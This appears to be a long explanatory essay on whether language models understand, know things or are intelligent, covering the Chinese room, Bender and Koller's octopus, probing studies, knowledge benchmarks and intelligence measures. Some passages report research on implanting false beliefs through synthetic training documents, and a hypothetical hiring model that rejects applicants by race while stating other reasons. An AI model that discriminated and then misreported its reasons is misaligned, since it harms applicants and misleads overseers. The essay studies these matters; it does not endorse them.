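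Searle had considered a similar objection. He replied that the part of him that handles English knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese knows only which squiggle follows which. But his opponents deny that the Chinese part knows only this, so his reply assumes what he needs to show.

Searle thought that machines can think, since he regarded people as thinking machines, and he did not think that understanding requires a human body. He argued that a machine needs causal powers equal to the brain's to understand, and left open whether a different chemistry could provide them. However, he gave no test for these powers, so nobody can currently check whether a machine has them. Asking questions cannot be the test, because the Chinese room's answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's.

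### The octopus

Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller make a more specific argument, about what a system can learn from text. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation

M ⊆ E × I

which is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that someone can use it to convey, such as getting a listener to open a window. To understand an expression is to work out i from e.

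In their story, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. It handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it falls back on something B often said, "Cool idea, great job!" Finally, a bear attacks A. A has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them, but the octopus can't give any useful advice.

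The argument behind the story has four steps:

1. Meaning connects expressions with something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only form.
3. Form alone does not provide enough information to learn the connection.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets, and a sensitive enough test would expose this.

Many critics reject the claim that form provides too little information. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that this claim is most convincing if causal or informational contact is the only way to represent the world. Relations between words might instead mirror relations between things closely enough to represent them. As a small example, the network that learned Othello from lists of moves built a usable representation of a board it had never seen.

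*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reviews evidence that researchers can map a language model's representations of words onto a vision model's representations of images, and use the mapping to find the right visual concept for a word. Text therefore seems to contain much information about how similar visible things are to one another. But the researchers supply the mapping, and Freeborn would not count a translation scheme added later as part of the system, so the finding doesn't show that the language model itself connects "coconut" with coconuts.

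The argument's predictions have also held up poorly. In 2019 Bender and Koller sent A's plea about the bear to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" They also thought it would be absurd to expect a model trained only on program code to work out what a program outputs. Today's chatbots can give sensible advice about bears and often predict the output of a short program. These successes don't quite refute the argument, because developers now train most chatbots on more than text alone. Bender and Koller allow that a system could learn some meaning from photographs paired with text, or from data that mark how one sentence relates to another. They also accept that tests included in program code, which state the right output for a given input, give a partial link to meaning if the learner can recognise them. With these exceptions, their argument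 applies to few current products.

### Reference through a chain of speakers

Some philosophers of language reject the second step, that the training data are only form. Nobody alive has met Napoleon, but we can still talk about him. On a view developed by Saul Kripke and others, this is because people who knew him used his name, others picked it up from them, and a chain of speakers and writers connects our use of the name to him. A model trained on their texts may inherit this link.

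Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a speaker can refer to someone while knowing very little about them. Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which claims that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. Gödel proved this, so Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is false. Yet when Luke texts the sentence to a friend, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not refer to anyone. Luke's word refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. If a model trained on the same sentence repeats it, its word may refer for the same reason.

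Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model belongs to such a community, and whether it must intend to use names as others do. They warn against demanding more of models than of children, who refer to things without thinking about reference. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and learned to communicate through a text screen. Most people would presumably accept that Izzy's words refer to things outside the chamber. But Izzy is a person who can want to get out, so someone who thinks reference requires intentions could accept that his words refer and still deny that the model's do.

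Inherited reference would answer the objection that a model's words are about nothing, but it wouldn't show that the model understands what they are about. Luke, for example, refers to Peano but understands almost nothing about him. Mandelkern and Linzen themselves note that Bender and Koller were mainly asking whether a model can learn the relation between words and things, not whether its words stand in that relation.

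Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts the chain but finds it insufficient, because it doesn't explain how a model keeps Paris, France, apart from Paris, Texas, which depends on structures inside the model. Rhee also describes a stricter proposal by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, who hold that direct contact with the world is unnecessary but relations among words are not enough. In their view, a model's internal states must carry information about the world and have a history of selection that gives them the function of carrying it. Researchers could at least partly check both conditions, using probes and interventions for the information and training records for the history.

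### Alex and Alex B.

Chen and colleagues give an example in which the only difference is an AI system's history with two people. An AI therapist has learned about a patient, Alex, over many conversations. It has never met another woman, Alex B., but she is so similar that conversations with her would have left it in exactly the same internal state. The question is whether the system understands Alex but not Alex B.

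The example is modelled on the philosopher Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet where the liquid in the lakes looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knows the chemistry, people on Earth and Twin Earth have the same beliefs about their liquids, but "water" refers to a different substance on each planet.

Neither a test of the AI therapist's answers nor a probe could tell the two women apart. If Alex B. came in tomorrow, the system would presumably help her just as well. It is therefore hard to see, on a purely ability-based or model-based account, why it would understand only one of them. Someone who thinks understanding requires the right history can say that it understands only Alex. This view has some merit, since a doctor's notes on Alex are about Alex even if every line also fits a stranger. But the example mainly shows that history can determine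 whom the system's information is about, and it gives little reason to think that history improves the understanding.

An investigator can check a history, unlike Searle's causal powers, but not by examining the model alone. The conversation logs would be enough for the therapist, but for "Napoleon" the investigator would need to know what was in the training data and where it came from. Checking gets harder when developers train models on text that other models wrote, a practice that Chen and colleagues say weakens the link to the real world. Someone also has to decide how direct the link must be.

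### Cameras, robots and tools

Many current systems process images, control robots or use software tools, which gives them more contact with the world than the octopus had. An image classifier may label a picture "class 949". The number means nothing by itself, but it is connected to strawberries because people assigned it to photographs of them. Similarly, a model that runs programs during training has access to their inputs and outputs, which Bender and Koller said were missing from bare code. Chen and colleagues cite Toolformer and ReAct, two methods for connecting language models to outside tools, as examples of direct contact with the world.

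A system's sensors limit its contact with the world. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) compares what language provides to an index into a system's own perception, so whatever the system cannot look up there is lost. A model with a camera might look up the colour of cinnamon but not its smell. A camera also adds little to an understanding of leases, because obligations are not visible. Human lawyers, too, learn much of their subject from texts.

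Bender and Koller also cite evidence that children don't learn a language from television. For example, Dutch children who chose to watch German programmes did not pick up German. But television combines words with moving pictures, so if this evidence applied to machines, it would also count against many models trained on images. It is probably better evidence about how children learn than about what a machine could learn.

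Adding this equipment doesn't answer Searle's argument. He imagined himself inside a robot, where some of the Chinese characters he receives come from a camera and some of those he hands out move the robot's legs. He doesn't know this, and the camera only gives him more characters. McCarthy's reply works here too, since the question is whether the robot understands, not whether the man inside does. But anyone convinced by the original room argument will probably be convinced by the robot version too.

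### Whether some understanding has to be felt

The case for requiring experience is strongest for emotions. Chen and colleagues quote Stephen Turner on a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is. The mother means that her daughter hasn't had the experiences needed to understand love, not that she is using the word incorrectly. Similarly, understanding someone who is grieving seems to involve imagining how their loss feels, which may be impossible for anyone who has never felt grief.

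The philosopher Frank Jackson's "knowledge argument" supports a similar conclusion. In it, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room knows every physical fact about colour vision, yet when she first sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. A model trained on thousands of memoirs by widows might likewise lack a widow's knowledge of what being widowed is like.

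Experience could matter in two ways. It could be part of understanding grief, or only the way people usually come to understand it. Chen and colleagues find it more plausible that experience is at most a necessary cause. Perhaps having loved is the only way to build an internal model of love, but the understanding would still consist of the model. If so, it is an open question whether a machine could build an equally good model from memoirs. Even people may not need the exact experience, since a counsellor who has never lost a child may still understand a parent who has.

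Another proposal is that understanding involves a distinctive feeling that something has become clear. Chen and colleagues cite work by J. D. Trout and Henk de Regt on how unreliable this feeling is in people. A student can feel that a proof is clear and then be unable to reproduce it. This unreliability is a good reason not to define understanding by the feeling, but it doesn't affect the argument about grief, which depends on having felt grief, not on feeling that one understands it.

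In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, the blogger Andy Masley (2026) defends a more general separation between understanding and experience. Masley relies on Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to be someone, and access consciousness, in which information is available to many parts of a mind at once. Masley argues that human thinking and understanding mostly don't depend on consciousness, and that where they do, they need only forms of access consciousness that current models can replicate. Masley doesn't claim that models feel anything.

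Masley compares "think" with "lift" and "compute". Before there were machines, only people and some animals lifted things, and "computer" was once a job title, but nobody now objects to saying that a forklift lifts or that a laptop computes. These comparisons show that a word can come to apply to machines as well as living things, though not that "understand" already does. Masley also points out that people who deny that AI can think often infer that it will never discover anything new. An AI model's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture shows that this inference is wrong, whether or not the model felt anything. The word "mostly" allows exceptions, however, and grief and love are the obvious candidates.

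Searle linked understanding to consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes, however, that a program might create understanding without consciousness, and that a robot might be conscious without understanding language. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes "functional understanding", roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied, experiential understanding that people have.

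There is currently no accepted way to check whether a machine has experiences. Asking a model doesn't help, because it can generate talk about consciousness from its training data, as *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) argues. Removing the word "consciousness" from the data would not be enough, since people mention thoughts and feelings almost everywhere. Denials are weak evidence for the same reason. In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-32b's output includes a denial that it has experiences, but the reasoning starts from its being an AI developed by Alibaba Cloud, not from any apparent observation of itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results that might support access consciousness but don't directly address phenomenal consciousness.

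Researchers disagree about what to assume in the meantime. The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2026), in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, thinks consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. Steve Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, doubts both "of course AI is not conscious" and "your AI is probably already conscious".

### Which disagreements are about facts

A disagreement is factual if at least one side is wrong about how things are, whatever each side means by "understand". How much a system can learn about the world from text alone is a factual question, and experiments have begun to answer it. Whether a particular model's training data can be traced back to Napoleon is also a factual question. Researchers could also test whether bereaved counsellors predict their clients' needs better than other counsellors do. Whether any machine has experiences is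 presumably a factual question too, although nobody knows how to answer it.

The dispute about Alex B. is over the word, since both sides can agree on the system's history, its internal state and everything it would say to either woman. Whether inherited reference is enough for meaning also depends partly on how meaning is defined. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts reference with what the philosopher Gottlob Frege called sense, roughly the way an expression presents the thing it refers to. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense. If meaning is only reference, a text-trained model's representations are meaningless unless they refer indirectly, but they may well capture something like sense.

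It is harder to tell whether the dispute over the Chinese room is only about words. Searle and McCarthy would expect the same answers from the room, which suggests that it is. Searle would deny this, because he thought there were clear cases of understanding and that a computer's understanding was plainly "zero". If there is a further fact about whether the characters mean anything to the system, they disagree about it, but neither offers a way to find out who is right.

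Where the dispute is about what "understanding" should mean, the choice of definition can depend on its purpose. A clinic that uses software to screen patients for depression has little reason to require that the software has felt sad. But someone who has just lost a parent may want to talk to a person who has been through the same thing, and could reasonably say that only someone with that experience understands.

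## What it takes for a model to know something

People who doubt that a model can understand grief may still say that it knows when the Second World War ended. Knowing seems to require less than understanding, and it has a much older definition, justified true belief. Mary knows that there are five oranges on the table if there are five, she believes there are five, and she has a good reason, such as having counted them. Some researchers also use this definition to decide what counts as genuine learning.

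### Justified true belief

Requiring a justification excludes lucky guesses, but not every kind of luck. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier described people who have a justified true belief and still don't seem to know. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, retell a later case of this kind. John sees an animal in a field, takes it for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. The animal is a dog, but a sheep is also in the field, hidden from his view. John's belief is true and he has a reason for it, yet he is right only by luck. Philosophers still disagree about what to add to the definition to exclude such cases.

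A model could be in John's position. Suppose a developer trains it on invented news reports that a company has moved to Leeds, and the company then happens to move there. The training data would support the model's answer that the company is in Leeds, but the answer would be true only by coincidence.

Truth is the easiest of the definition's three parts to check in a machine, at least for settled facts. Belief is harder to check because a model gives a fairly high probability to almost any grammatical sentence. Fierro and colleagues therefore count a model as believing something only if its confidence is high compared with the alternatives. To check justification, a researcher could trace an answer to a training document or ask the model for its reasoning. But documents can be wrong, and the stated reasoning may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Herrmann and Levinstein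 (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give the example of a model that interviews job applicants, rejects some because of their race and offers different reasons.

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, most of them philosophers or computer scientists. The philosophers' most popular definition, which 62% of them favoured, requires knowledge to come from "intellectual virtue", roughly meaning that someone aims at the truth and reaches it because of that aim. This definition excludes John's case, because he reached the truth by accident, but nobody has a good test for intellectual virtue in a machine. The survey included a question about whether language models currently know anything. Among the philosophers, 11% said yes and 54% said no. The computer scientists were almost evenly split, with 34% saying yes and 31% no.

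### Newell's knowledge level

The computer scientist Allen Newell avoided most of these difficulties in his 1982 paper "The Knowledge Level". He defined knowledge as whatever an observer has to attribute to an agent to predict its choices from its goals. The prediction relies on a principle of rationality, which states that if an agent knows an action will lead to one of its goals, it will choose that action.

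Suppose a delivery robot that has to reach the station quickly takes a long detour instead of the short route across a bridge. An observer can explain this by saying that the robot knows the bridge is closed, and can then predict that it will avoid the bridge on the way back too. The observer doesn't need to find a sentence about the bridge in the robot's memory or ask what justifies the knowledge. But the robot would make the same detour if it were wrong about the bridge, so what Newell calls knowledge doesn't have to be true and is closer to what philosophers call belief.

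Newell's method only works if the observer has some idea of the agent's goals. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that researchers can apply it to language models, since it isn't clear that models have preferences. Economists find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a model can't collect winnings and may not care about money. The objection is weaker for the software agents of 2026 than for chatbots, because people give the agents explicit goals, such as repairing a program. If an agent repeatedly edits one file to fix a fault, an observer can reasonably use the method to infer where the agent believes the fault is.

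### From one right answer to many

Most researchers use simpler operational definitions, the least strict of which requires only one correct answer. Following a method from 2019, many studies count a model as knowing a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". But a model may complete that sentence with "Berlin" and complete "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg". It would be strange to say that such a model knows the capital of Germany.

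A stricter test requires a model to answer correctly however the question is asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, applied a lenient and a strict test to 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact was that the band Oasis played their first show at the Boardwalk club. Under the lenient test, a model "encodes" a fact if it can usually supply the missing piece in at least one of two tasks that begin with the original Wikipedia text. Under the strict test, it "knows" the fact if it usually answers all four questions about it correctly. For the Oasis fact, two questions ask where the band first played, in different words, and two ask which band played its first show at the Boardwalk.

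GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without extended reasoning they failed the strict test on roughly a quarter to a third of them. So the same model can know nearly all the facts or only about 70% of them, depending on the definition. Rewording a question made no significant difference in this study, but reversing it did. Among the facts it encoded, GPT-5 reached the required standard on 83% of the original questions but only 74% of the reversed ones. Reversed questions were no harder when the models could choose from several answers, so the models could often recognise an answer they failed to produce.

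A third test, based on a definition that Fierro and colleagues discuss, requires a model to accept everything that follows logically from a belief and nothing that contradicts it. They tested Llama-3-8B on the fact that platypuses are mammals. The model accepted the fact and also answered that platypuses have fur. But it answered that mammals don't lay eggs and that platypuses do, which together imply that platypuses aren't mammals, so by this definition it didn't know that platypuses are mammals.

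That verdict seems too harsh. Many people who know about platypuses would also answer "no" if asked whether mammals lay eggs, because they would take the question to be about mammals in general. People don't accept all the consequences of their beliefs either. If they did, anyone who knew the axioms of arithmetic would know every theorem. A weaker, more realistic version requires only that a belief mostly leads to correct answers on relevant questions, and Llama-3-8B passes it. The tester then has to decide which consequences are relevant, much as the tester of an image classifier has to decide which features should matter.

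### Ranking true answers above false ones

A model's first answer may also depend on how the software picks tokens. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore define knowledge of a fact by how a model scores many possible answers. They pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and calculate

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

For example, the question of where the Empire State Building is might have three correct answers ("New York City", "New York" and "NYC") and four wrong ones ("Chicago", "Boston", "Philadelphia" and "Los Angeles"), which makes 3 × 4 = 12 pairs. If the model scores "New York City" and "New York" above all four wrong answers, it ranks eight pairs correctly. If it scores "NYC" above only "Los Angeles", that adds one more. K, the share of pairs ranked correctly, is then 9/12, or 0.75. Perfect knowledge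 would give a K of 1, and random scores would give about 0.5. The full definition averages K over different wordings of the question, but the experiment used only one wording per question.

The result depends on whether the scores are external or internal. External scores use only the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs. An internal score comes from a probe that reads the network's activity while the network processes a question and an answer. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge if the probe ranks the answers better than any external score does.

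One real example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name, and Gemma 2 9B assigned the answer "BMW" a probability of 0.76. There were two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which made eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

| Source of the scores | Pairs ranked correctly | K |
|---|---|---|
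| Probability of producing the answer | 3 | 0.375 |
| The same, adjusted for the answer's length | 2 | 0.25 |
| Probability of replying "True" when asked to check the answer | 5 | 0.625 |
| Probe | 8 | 1 |

The researchers asked three models with 7 to 9 billion weights about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They collected 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it was missing. The probe beat the best external score for every model and every type of question, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

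The researchers trained the probe on other facts, so it couldn't have stored the answers to the test questions, and most of the information must have come from the model. Whether the model knows something it never produces is partly a matter of definition. Someone who judges knowledge by what a system can do will probably say no, and someone who judges it by what a system contains will say yes. We say people know a name that is on the tip of their tongue, but usually because they remember it later or recognise it when they hear it.

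Calderon and colleagues suggest that a model may be able to recall some hidden knowledge when given the right context. In their study, extended reasoning also helped models built for it to recover 40% to 65% of the facts they encoded but couldn't reliably recall. None of these facts required several steps to work out, so the extra text probably helped the models retrieve stored information. Gekhman and colleagues tested only fairly small models without extended reasoning, so their 40% figure may not hold for the best models of 2026.

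### When an internal state counts as a belief

The probe in that experiment separates correct answers from wrong ones, but this alone doesn't make the representation it reads a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for belief, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

The first condition is accuracy, meaning that a representation of what is true should mostly be right about things the model had every chance to learn. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", and the probes seemed to meet this condition. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently picked up something that correlated with truth in the original sentences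 but wasn't truth.

The same experiment bears on coherence, which requires beliefs to be reasonably consistent with one another and to stay the same when a statement is reworded. If a probe indicates that a model believes both that Paris is in France and that it isn't, either the model is incoherent or the probe is measuring something other than belief. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success with negation depends more on the model than on the probe. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that it also depends on which layer is probed. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" misclassified almost all negated sentences, but in the middle layers it classified them well.

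Uniformity requires the model to represent truth in the same way across subjects, so that a probe trained on cities also works on sums. Poulis and colleagues measured this by how often a probe scores a true statement higher than a false one, so guessing would again score 0.5. A probe trained on one-step sums scored 0.96 on simple statements about cities. One counting task used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." But a probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on these lists of five. A probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82, so the information was present but in a different form. All four models in the study had fewer than 10 billion weights, so larger ones may be more uniform.

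The last condition, use, requires the representation to influence what the model does, as a belief would. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If a researcher alters the model's representation of whether umbrellas keep people dry, and the model switches from the umbrella to the newspaper, it was probably using that representation.

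Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether models use what they have learned by giving them false beliefs. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 artificial documents for each false claim, for instance that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Then they set tasks that involved the claim only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Except with the most absurd claims, the models usually relied on what they had learned from the documents. They also tended to defend it when a second model argued against it. When the researchers put a claim in the prompt instead, the model used it but often gave it up when challenged.

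One model was trained to accept that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, when it weakens with the square. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This model does well on use but badly on coherence, and it is hard to say which law it believes. Herrmann and Levinstein would probably say that the more often this happens, the less useful it is to talk about the model's beliefs.

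### Whether models can tell what they know

A model that knows many facts can still be a poor guide to which of its answers to trust. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, tested this with 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. They told the models to answer only if confident, since declining was better than being wrong. The main score is

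index = 100 × (correct answers − wrong answers) / all questions

A model that declined every question would score 0, and only three of the 36 models scored higher. The researchers also report a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right.

In late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard put Gemini 4 Carbon first with an index of 54, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Some figures in the table were unpublished and have been calculated from the published ones using the 2025 formulas.

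| Model | Correct | Wrong | Index | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39% | 49% | −10 | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | 31% | 4.8 | 49% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 22% | −6 | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 68% | 22% | 46 | about 69% |

Fable 5.1 had a far higher index than the 2025 models mainly because it got many more questions right. When it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one instead of declining about two thirds of the time, more often than Claude 4.1 Opus. The two rates aren't fully comparable, because Fable 5.1 missed fewer questions and those were probably harder. But a high index isn't enough to show that a model recognises the limits of its knowledge. Claude 4.5 Haiku got far fewer questions right but was much better at declining when it didn't have the answer.

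A model may also contain information about its own uncertainty and answer anyway. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o got 63.7% of multiple-choice questions right when it had to answer. It was then allowed to decline, and its confidence in the first round predicted when it would, with an effect about ten times as large as that of other predictors, such as question difficulty. So GPT-4o had a usable signal of what it knew. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) found that models have separate representations of whether a mathematics problem can be solved and whether they will say it can. A model could therefore represent a problem as unsolvable and still write out a solution.

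These findings suggest that the fix depends on whether a model has a signal of its own uncertainty. If it has none, developers need to give it one. If it has one but doesn't use it, they could reward the model for declining to answer when the signal shows high uncertainty. Jackson and colleagues note that most benchmarks reward guessing instead, because a guess might earn a point and declining never does.

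### Knowing that a bridge fell

Someone can know that a bridge fell without understanding why. In Big Questions Online's *What Is the Difference Between Knowledge and Understanding?*, the philosopher Michael Strevens illustrates this difference with Watson, the IBM computer that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* Watson could answer that Aeolic was a dialect of Ancient Greek. Strevens is willing to call this knowledge, if knowledge means retrieving facts quickly and reliably, but he thinks Watson had no grasp of what made its answers right. Strevens was in the same situation as a boy, when he knew that covalent bonds hold water molecules together but couldn't have explained what "covalent" meant.

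Strevens thinks Watson's statistical method was the obstacle, because it found correlations between words and not the causes behind them. That may well be true of Watson, but it doesn't follow for every system that learns from statistics. The network that learned Othello only from lists of moves built a representation of the board and used it.

Chen and colleagues point out that many philosophers treat understanding as a kind of knowledge, such as knowledge of explanations. On that view, understanding differs from other knowledge in what a person knows. But the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in November 1940, and someone who has merely heard that the wind brought it down knows the cause in a sense, yet may be unable to use that knowledge. The table applies the tests of knowledge to this person and adds a counterfactual question.

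| Test | Question about the bridge | Can this person pass? |
|---|---|---|
| One right answer | What happened to the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1940? | Yes |
| Rewording and reversal | Which bridge in Washington State collapsed that November? | Yes |
| Ranking | Is "it collapsed" a better answer than "it burned down"? | Yes |
| Consequences | Could drivers cross it that Christmas? | Yes |
| Counterfactual | Would a deeper, stiffer deck have made the collapse less likely? | Only by guessing |

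The consequence test comes closest to detecting the difference, though its result depends on which consequences the tester chooses. Anyone can work out that a fallen bridge carries no traffic, but answering the counterfactual question requires some idea of how the wind made a thin, flexible deck twist more and more violently.

Even that question is a weak test for a language model, because engineering textbooks often use the collapse as an example, and the model may have stored the explanation as well as the fact. A tester could instead describe a new footbridge that sways in the wind and ask which of several design changes would steady it and which would make it sway more.

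## Measures of machine intelligence

A model that can identify which design changes would steady a footbridge has some understanding of bridges, but it may be unable to plan a holiday or learn a card game. People usually use "intelligence" to mean an ability that would help with all three. Because the word covers so much, researchers trying to measure it in machines have measured quite different things.

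### A field, a property and a goal

The phrase "artificial intelligence" names a field of research, as in "she works in artificial intelligence". The word "intelligent" describes a property that a system can have to some degree, as in "this model is more intelligent than the last one". One goal of the field is a machine roughly as versatile as a person, which many researchers call artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese article on the lack of consensus about AGI, traces the term to a little-noticed 1997 paper by the physicist Mark Gubrud. A few years later, the researcher Shane Legg suggested the same phrase as a book title. By then people were calling even spam filters "artificial intelligence", and Legg's colleagues wanted a name for the original ambition.

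Bender argues that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. People apply the term to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, choose chess moves, translate, recommend products and match photographs of the same person. In her view these are separate systems built for separate purposes, and the shared name creates the illusion of one thing that can learn flexibly. She says it was a marketing term from the start, because McCarthy and his co-proposers needed a name that would cover diverse projects and appeal to a funder.

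She is right that success in predicting proteins is no evidence about chatbots, although a headline about "AI" can make it seem so. But her claim that all these systems are purpose-built fits the language models of 2026 less well. The model that disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture was general-purpose, and such models also translate and write programs. It therefore makes sense to ask how general such a system's abilities are, and answering that requires a measure.

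### Intelligence tests for people

Psychologists don't agree on a definition of intelligence either. Nguyen mentions a collection of about 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Psychologists agree more on how to measure intelligence. They give many people a range of short tests, such as explaining words, continuing a series of numbers and repeating a list of digits, and compare each person with others of the same age. The resulting IQ is therefore a position in a population, not an absolute quantity. Psychologists usually set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so a score of 115 is better than about 84% of people.

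People who do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, g. In the simplest model, g accounts for all the correlations between tests, and the correlation between any two is

r = λ₁ × λ₂

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the correlations of each test with g. If vocabulary has a correlation of 0.8 with g and shape puzzles one of 0.7, people's scores on the two should correlate at 0.56. Real scores are more complicated, so the widely used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory has three levels. As *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains, g is at the top, broad abilities such as short-term memory and processing speed are in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities are at the bottom.

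Bender objects that the idea of a single number for a person's cognitive abilities comes from race science. That history is a good reason to use the number carefully, but the correlations still exist.

There may be no equivalent of g among machines, even if g summarizes differences between people well. People have similar brains, and whatever makes one person better with words, such as good health or schooling, may also help with puzzles. A calculator does arithmetic better than any person but has no vocabulary, and no similar common cause connects its abilities with those of a translation program.

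Language models' scores on different tests seem to rise together. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies in which models' abilities correlated strongly with the amount of computing used in pretraining. But this common factor may only reflect the size of the training run. We can infer from a person's high verbal score that they are probably quite good at remembering a route, but we have to test a model on both.

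### Reaching goals in many environments

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that doesn't refer to people at all. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions, and an environment could be a maze, a game of chess or a market. The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

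where π is the agent and μ an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and Σ means adding up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate. Simple environments count most, because each extra bit halves the weight.

Suppose there are only two environments, a maze with a 3-bit description and a trading game with a 10-bit one. Agent A scores 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 in the game, while agent B scores 0.8 and 1.0. Their totals are

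A: 2^(−3) × 0.9 + 2^(−10) × 0.1 ≈ 0.113

B: 2^(−3) × 0.8 + 2^(−10) × 1.0 ≈ 0.101

A wins, although it is nearly useless at the game that B plays perfectly, because the maze counts 128 times as much.

The result also depends on the language we use for the descriptions, just as the length of a rule did when we tested whether a model had compressed its data. If another language describes the maze in 10 bits and the game in 3, A's total falls to 0.013 and B's rises to 0.126. Switching between two general-purpose languages changes the length of any description by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can be large, and here 7 bits are enough to reverse the ranking. Someone who wanted a particular agent to score highest could look for a language that favours it.

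No program can calculate K for every environment, so researchers can only approximate the score. The definition is still useful as an explication, because it specifies what "a wide range" means and applies equally to a person, a rat and a program. But the score does not depend on how an agent came by its abilities, so an agent with a stored response for every situation, like Block's conversation machine, would score as well as one that worked out what to do.

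### Learning new skills efficiently

François Chollet, who holds that neural networks mostly interpolate, proposed a measure in 2019 that does take this into account. He argued that skill alone is a poor guide to intelligence, because developers can produce almost any level of skill at a known task with enough training data or hand-written rules. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, or roughly

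efficiency = difficulty of the new skills acquired / (prior knowledge + experience)

If two players with the same background reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 10 rounds and the other after 1,000, the quicker learner is more intelligent by this measure. This is true even if the slower one keeps practising and eventually wins every match.

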